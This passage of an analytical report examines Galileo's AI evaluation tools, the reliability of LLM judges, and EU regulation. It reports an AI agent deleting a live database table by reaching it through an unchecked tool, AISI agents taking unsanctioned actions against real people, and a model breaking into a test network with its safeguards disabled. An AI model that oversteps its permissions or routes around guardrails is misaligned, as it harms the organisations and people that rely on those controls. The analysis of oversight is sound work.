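The retailer's agent, with one question and a short policy page, would stay well under the limit on any of these, but an agent that had worked through a long case file would not. Heavy traffic slows the checks further. Bronsdon said Galileo hosted Luna-2 on a cheaper processor, the L4, but the documentation now rules out L4s for guardrails.

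The figure of 20 million requests a day comes from Google Cloud, which rents computers to Galileo and so has a commercial reason to promote it. Google Cloud also gives the delay as 300 milliseconds, so the two slogans describe different measurements. Goel and colleagues report that Luna-2 handles over 100 billion tokens a month. At the average length of the checks in their price comparison, that is fewer than 3 million checks a day. Google Cloud may have counted other kinds of request, or a different period.

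Goel and colleagues also say that Luna-2 saves customers over $30 million a year. The same volume would cost about $2.4 million a year with GPT-4.1, at the $2 per million tokens they quote, and $48 million with GPT-4, at Bronsdon's price of $50 per thousand checks. The claim therefore makes sense only if customers would otherwise have paid for a judge much more expensive than GPT-4.1.

The weakest figure is the 95% accuracy of Eval-G1, which Splunk planned to release in November 2026. Hilts announced "95% benchmark accuracy" without naming the benchmark or saying how many of its examples were bad. A program that passed all of the million answers above would be 99% accurate without catching any bad ones. Splunk's product page lists "up to 0.95 F1", which is a best case.

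Figures of about 95% have recurred in descriptions of Galileo's products for years. VentureBeat's *Galileo's Luna redefines GenAI evaluation* reported accuracy of 95% or higher for the first Luna after customization. Galileo's documentation gives Luna-2 an F1 of 0.95, and Galileo has also claimed 95% as its customers' average. Splunk's *Agent and model evaluation* promises "around 95%" after a user corrects about five scores. Galileo's less prominent figures are lower. Bronsdon's launch chart gave Luna-2 an accuracy of 0.88, with the same price and average delay that the documentation lists beside 0.95. Galileo's *AI Reliability Platform* lists 0.87 and 0.88, but its table is probably wrong about at least one model, because it gives Luna-1 and Luna-2 identical sizes and scores, and the first Luna that Galileo published was a much smaller model.

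### Eval-G1 is probably Luna

The published tests of Luna-2 apply to Eval-G1 if it is the same model under a new name, but buyers have much less evidence for judging it if Splunk has trained a new one.

Eval-G1 has the same single-token, shared-model design as Luna-2. This alone is weak evidence of a link between them, because *Our Own Jev* describes the same basic design and has no connection with Galileo. The address of the Eval-G1 page on Splunk's website is stronger evidence, because it still contains the words "luna evaluation models". Splunk also sells an "evaluation tuner" that expands a few expert labels into a training set and trains a custom Eval-G1 evaluator on it. Splunk's *Luna Studio* describes almost the same process for Luna.

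Eval-G1 therefore almost certainly descends from Luna. Splunk has not said whether it also changed the base model or the training data, and its speed figures don't show whether it did. Hilts gives about 100 milliseconds, 2.5 times faster than an LLM judge, which implies about a quarter of a second for the judge. Splunk's product page gives a third of a second for Eval-G1 and 2 to 5 seconds for the judge.

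### The GenAI Productionize conferences

Galileo also made its case through two free online conferences. It held the first, GenAI Productionize 2024, on 13 March 2024. The agenda in Galileo's *GenAI Productionize 2024* (2024) opens with Ya Xu, who was LinkedIn's head of AI at the time, and continues with panels on how companies adopt and build generative AI. Galileo's head of product demonstrated how to build a customer-support chatbot, and the founders closed with predictions.

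Much of the advice was sensible, and some of it conflicted with the sales pitch. The panel from Google, Chegg and Procter & Gamble said that "eyeballing is not evaluation". Craig Wiley of Databricks, a data and AI company, recommended automatic evaluation as a cheap first pass over large amounts of data. But for complex or risky uses, Galileo's *Practical Tips for GenAI System Evaluation* says "nothing beats having a human-in-the-loop". Wiley also told companies to keep updating the documents their search tools draw on, which would have kept the retailer from quoting its old returns policy.

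The four-hour GenAI Productionize 2.0 followed on 29 October 2024, two weeks after Galileo announced its $45 million funding round. Galileo's *GenAI Productionize 2.0* lists sessions on the financial return from AI, running it in large companies, evaluation and agents, and live demonstrations of three new Galileo features. Galileo billed each event as an "industry-first summit".

The speakers at the second event had closer ties to the host. Of the eleven outside speakers on the first agenda, one came from Comcast, which Galileo later named among its customers and partners, and Wiley came from Databricks, whose venture arm invested that October. At the second event, at least six of the fourteen outside speakers had such ties:

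- Twilio, HP and ServiceTitan were on Galileo's list of customers and partners.
- Databricks and ServiceNow had just invested, as SiliconANGLE's *AI observability firm Galileo raises $45M to improve AI model accuracy* (2024) reported.
- Writer's chief technology officer endorses Galileo in Galileo's *Prevent AI hallucinations at scale*.

HP's speaker, Alex Klug, also calls Luna "a game changer for the industry" on Galileo's website. Such ties make the speakers' presence weak evidence for the product, but they don't imply that the speakers are insincere. A company naturally invites people it knows, and a customer may be satisfied for good reasons.

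Galileo published Xu's keynote as a blog post within about two weeks, and did the same with other sessions. Bronsdon's account of the panel on AI infrastructure recommends evaluation models "like Luna" and ends by inviting readers to register for the second conference. *You're invited to GenAI Productionize 2.0*, a special edition of The Deep View's newsletter made with Galileo, was filled with praise from earlier attendees. There is no sign of a third conference.

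### Rankings as advertising

Galileo's Hallucination Index reached a wider audience by ranking well-known models. The July 2024 edition gave the models documents of different lengths and used Galileo's context-adherence metric to score whether their answers kept to those documents. APMdigest's *Galileo Releases New Hallucination Index* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash offered the best value for money and Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct was the best open-source model. Chatterji said the aim was to test models on realistic business tasks, because existing benchmarks were often academic.

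Galileo applied the same idea to agents with the Agent Leaderboard, launched in February 2025. It ranked models by how well they chose and used tools, again with a Galileo metric.

Both rankings gave developers free information about models they were considering, and both promoted the metrics that Galileo sells. The rankings' accuracy depends on those metrics. If a judge regularly scores one model's style of answer too low, that model drops in the table, and readers can't tell this from a real weakness. Newer models have long since replaced the 2024 winners, and a retailer choosing a model today would learn more from testing candidates on a few hundred of its own customers' questions than from either ranking.

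## How commercial evaluation relates to AI assurance and safety

When the headphone retailer scores its agent's replies, it checks its own work and keeps the results. People also use the word "evaluation" for two other activities.

| Activity | Who tests | What they test | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company checking its own application | The company, perhaps with a tool like Galileo's | One application, against criteria the company chose | The company |
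| AI assurance | The builder or an outside assessor | One application, against a standard that outsiders can read | Customers, regulators or others who did not build it |
| Frontier safety evaluation | Government institutes, specialist firms and AI developers | The most capable models, for dangerous abilities or tendencies | Developers and governments, sometimes the public |

In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a frontier safety evaluation to test whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI had planted a weak point in its earlier test networks. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), Zero Energy had no planted weak point, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs. Its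 predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured their capabilities rather than what the public could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when a model first completed a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences.

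A context-adherence score would not have revealed what AISI found, because testing whether replies match a returns policy doesn't involve giving the model a network to attack. Nor can a retailer use AISI's result to find out whether its agent quotes the right policy.

Private firms do frontier testing too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in one set of hacking tests, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Frontier testing techniques overlap with Galileo's. AISI gives away a testing framework that can use models as graders, and a tool for following an agent's work step by step.

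### Which failures the tools measure

The argument that tools like Galileo's make AI safer depends on four assumptions: the tools measure failures that matter, they measure them accurately, the results reach someone who can act on them, and companies use the tools honestly.

Some of the failures clearly matter. A customer who wrongly believes she has 60 days to return her headphones may lose her money, and agents can do more harm. In *Announcing Agent Control*, Sheth describes an agent that deleted a table from a live database at an unnamed Fortune 500 company. The developers had written a check for the delete command in the agent's database queries, but the agent reached the database through a different tool.

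This anecdote comes from a seller, but AISI has disclosed a related failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Commercial vendors and safety researchers now share an interest in catching agents that take unauthorised actions.

The customer decides what to measure. Suppose a company uses an agent to summarise job applications and rank the applicants. The company could score whether each summary matches the application but never compare how the agent ranks men and women. Every summary could then pass even if the ranking was discriminatory. The company could add a custom test for this, but the product does not require one. Companies have a stronger reason to measure failures that cost them money than failures that harm only other people.

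### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more LLM judges helps little if they all make the same mistakes, and two studies from 2026 measured how little.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. Each judge chose the better of two answers in 1,133 pairs for which the right choice was known. The researchers then measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that judges always err together. The average, written ρ, was 0.206. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of evidence:

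effective judges = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

For ten judges that gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5.

Better models had more strongly correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time on 400 of the pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, when one is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a dataset made for safety training, the same three judges chose correctly an average of 71% of the time.

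Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same on a task closer to context adherence. Nine models from seven families classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 examples, and the majority label counted as correct. The nine judges provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

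People also disagreed about many of Kohli's examples, which helps explain the low scores. But the difficulty of the examples accounted for only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong about 9% of the time.

These studies used general-purpose LLMs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* covers cheap models built for scoring, like Luna-2. Even at a high effort setting, LLM judges repeated nearly all of one such model's confident errors, so sending its doubtful cases to a costlier judge brought only small gains. The paper tested only two cheap models, neither of them Galileo's.

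All of this research measures only errors that judges share with each other, but the retailer also has to worry about errors that the judge shares with the agent. If models from different companies misread the same sentences, the judge may well misread the same clause in the returns policy as the agent and pass the agent's answer.

Agreement figures can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) covers 21 judge models from nine providers and 541,000 judgements. For every model, correcting for chance lowered the agreement rate by 33 to 41 percentage points. The correction matters because a judge that passed nine replies in ten at random would agree 82% of the time with people who also passed nine in ten. Some judges moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a vendor's benchmark result may be a poor guide to how a judge will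 perform on a buyer's own traffic.

The same paper found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts were often strongly biased by an answer's position. This counts against Splunk's claim that repeatable scores make an evaluator trustworthy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports position bias in a fairly strong judge, which changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Luna-2 scores one reply at a time, so it can't have this bias, though it may have others.

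The judges in *Reliability without Validity* showed almost none of the preference for long answers that researchers had reported in 2023. But many companies and researchers treat a judge's verdicts as facts, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). That paper's method accounts for the judge's error rates, much like the correction for a checker's false alarms in the million-answer example.

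Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to find the mistakes that judges share. Galileo already asks Luna Studio customers for a few hundred labelled examples, so they could do this if the labels came from people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, shows why other LLMs are a poor substitute for human labellers. Its three LLM judges agreed with each other far more than its three human annotators did, but they were consistent "with a shared model pattern rather than with human judgment".

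### From a score to an action

An accurate score prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Eighty-five percent said it was important to see when a model invents an answer, but 58% said they could reliably catch it. Splunk sells a product for this problem, so it benefits from the gap between those figures. The 58% may still be too high, given how many errors the judges in these studies missed.

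In the same survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not decided who is responsible when an agent misbehaves. Better evaluation scores will not help those organisations much until they assign that responsibility.

Guardrails partly avoid the problem because they act automatically. Galileo extended this idea in March 2026 with Agent Control, which is free under the Apache 2.0 licence. A developer adds one line of code to any function that needs supervision, such as one that issues refunds. When the agent calls that function, the software checks the input or output against the current rules. It can then allow the action, log it, warn about it, steer the agent towards something else or deny it. A denial raises an error before the action takes effect.

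The rules are kept outside the agent's code, so a compliance team can change a rule for every agent at once without asking each development team to rewrite its code. The rules can use plain pattern-matching, Luna or another company's evaluator.

The retailer could add a rule that denies refunds on orders more than 30 days old. This rule would need only the order date, not an AI judge, so the research on judges' errors wouldn't apply to it. I expect rules like this to be the product's clearest contribution to safety.

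Sheth (2026) goes further in *Meet Agent Control*, saying the software lets companies "categorically block bad outcomes", but it can do so only where a developer has added the line of code. If the retailer's agent can also issue refunds through a second tool that nobody has covered, the 30-day rule will not stop those refunds. The deleted database table in Sheth's story had the same cause. Strands Agents, an Amazon project that works with Agent Control, recommends a separate hard limit on which tools an agent can access when steering is not enough.

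### Scores that the customer controls

Galileo is paid by the companies whose agents its software scores. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but they sign a public opinion and can face penalties for negligence. Galileo issues no public verdict on its customers' agents, which makes the conflict less serious but also means that outsiders learn nothing from the scores.

A retailer that uses the scores only to improve its agent has little reason to cheat, since it would be fooling itself. It has more reason to once it wants to show the scores to a regulator or a business partner. It could lower the pass mark from 0.5 to 0.3, leave hard questions out of the test, or correct the evaluator whenever it disagrees with a score. Splunk encourages customers to correct scores, which makes sense for internal use because the retailer knows its own returns policy best. But an evaluator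 tuned this way measures how far the agent agrees with the company being assessed.

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that an outside test only shows how a system behaves at the time of the test, and AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for just four days. They can also point out that the retailer's software can score every reply for years and detect when a new prompt makes the agent worse.

Traces also provide an audit trail. An outside assessor could ignore the retailer's scores, draw a random sample of traces and have people label them. This would avoid both the tuned evaluator and the errors that judges share, so traces are probably more useful to an assessor than scores. The assessor would still need access to the traces and a way to confirm that the retailer had not deleted or changed any.

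Galileo has worked on making such records easier for outsiders to read. In March 2025, it and LangChain helped Cisco release AGNTCY, a set of open-source tools that let agents from different companies find, identify and message each other. That July, Cisco moved the project to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software. By then, more than 65 companies supported AGNTCY, according to the Linux Foundation (2025).

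Sheth told Outshift by Cisco that Galileo had contributed to the project's metrics and to a common format for traces. Each agent now exports its records in its own way, so a company may not be able to follow what happens when one vendor's voice agent talks to another vendor's sales agent. Sheth also suggested that an agent could decide whether to trust another by looking at the metrics and datasets used to evaluate it.

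Sharing an evaluation score in a common format would turn it into evidence for outsiders, which is a step towards assurance. But the format would only make the score readable, so a company receiving it would still need to know who chose the test, who labelled the answers and whether anyone independent had checked them.

Agent Control is a looser kind of shared infrastructure. Galileo's *Securing the Agentic Future* calls it an "open standard", though it is software that Galileo published, not a specification that a standards body has adopted. Sheth argued for open source partly because larger companies had bought three leading open-source guardrail projects within a year. Cisco announced its purchase of Galileo the following month. The Apache licence still lets other developers copy the code and continue developing it without Cisco.

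### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements that Galileo's customers are likely to face. It applies to companies that provide, deploy, import or distribute AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. According to the National Law Review, its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, unlike one that answers questions about headphones. These duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

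Most of the duties below fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name. The wording comes from Eduverse's copy of the legal text, *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, and from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*.

| Duty | What a tool like Galileo's could supply | What the provider would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Test against metrics and thresholds set in advance (Article 9) | Scores on a test set | A reason for choosing those metrics, and human labels to check the scores |
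| Record events automatically (Article 12) | Traces | Records of relevant events outside the agent |
| Let people oversee, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Alerts, traces and guardrails | Trained staff with the authority to step in |
| Declare the system's accuracy (Article 15) | An estimate of accuracy | A correction for the evaluator's own errors |
| Monitor the system after release (Article 72) | Scores on live traffic | Data from the companies that use the system |

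These tools could supply much of the raw material, especially the logs and monitoring, but not the judgement about which risks to measure. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the hiring company could not just score its summaries and ignore discrimination. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. A dashboard full of passing scores could encourage that habit.

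The Act also lets authorities see some of this evidence. Providers have to write technical documentation, including the monitoring plan, that authorities can use to assess whether the system complies. The European Commission is due to publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, so a company that buys a monitoring tool before then can't be sure the tool will record everything the template requires.

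From 2028, Illinois will require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Few of Galileo's customers build such models. A retailer or bank that builds an agent on someone else's model would not need such an audit.

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies to more of Galileo's customers but is voluntary. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework covers organisations of any size that build or use AI, and recommends that independent assessors, or staff who did not develop the system, take part in regular assessments. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which is also not binding, aims to build a profession of outside assessors and identifies their limited access to information about AI systems as an obstacle. A company with good traces could already give such an assessor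 a random sample of them each month, along with the human labels it used to check its evaluator.
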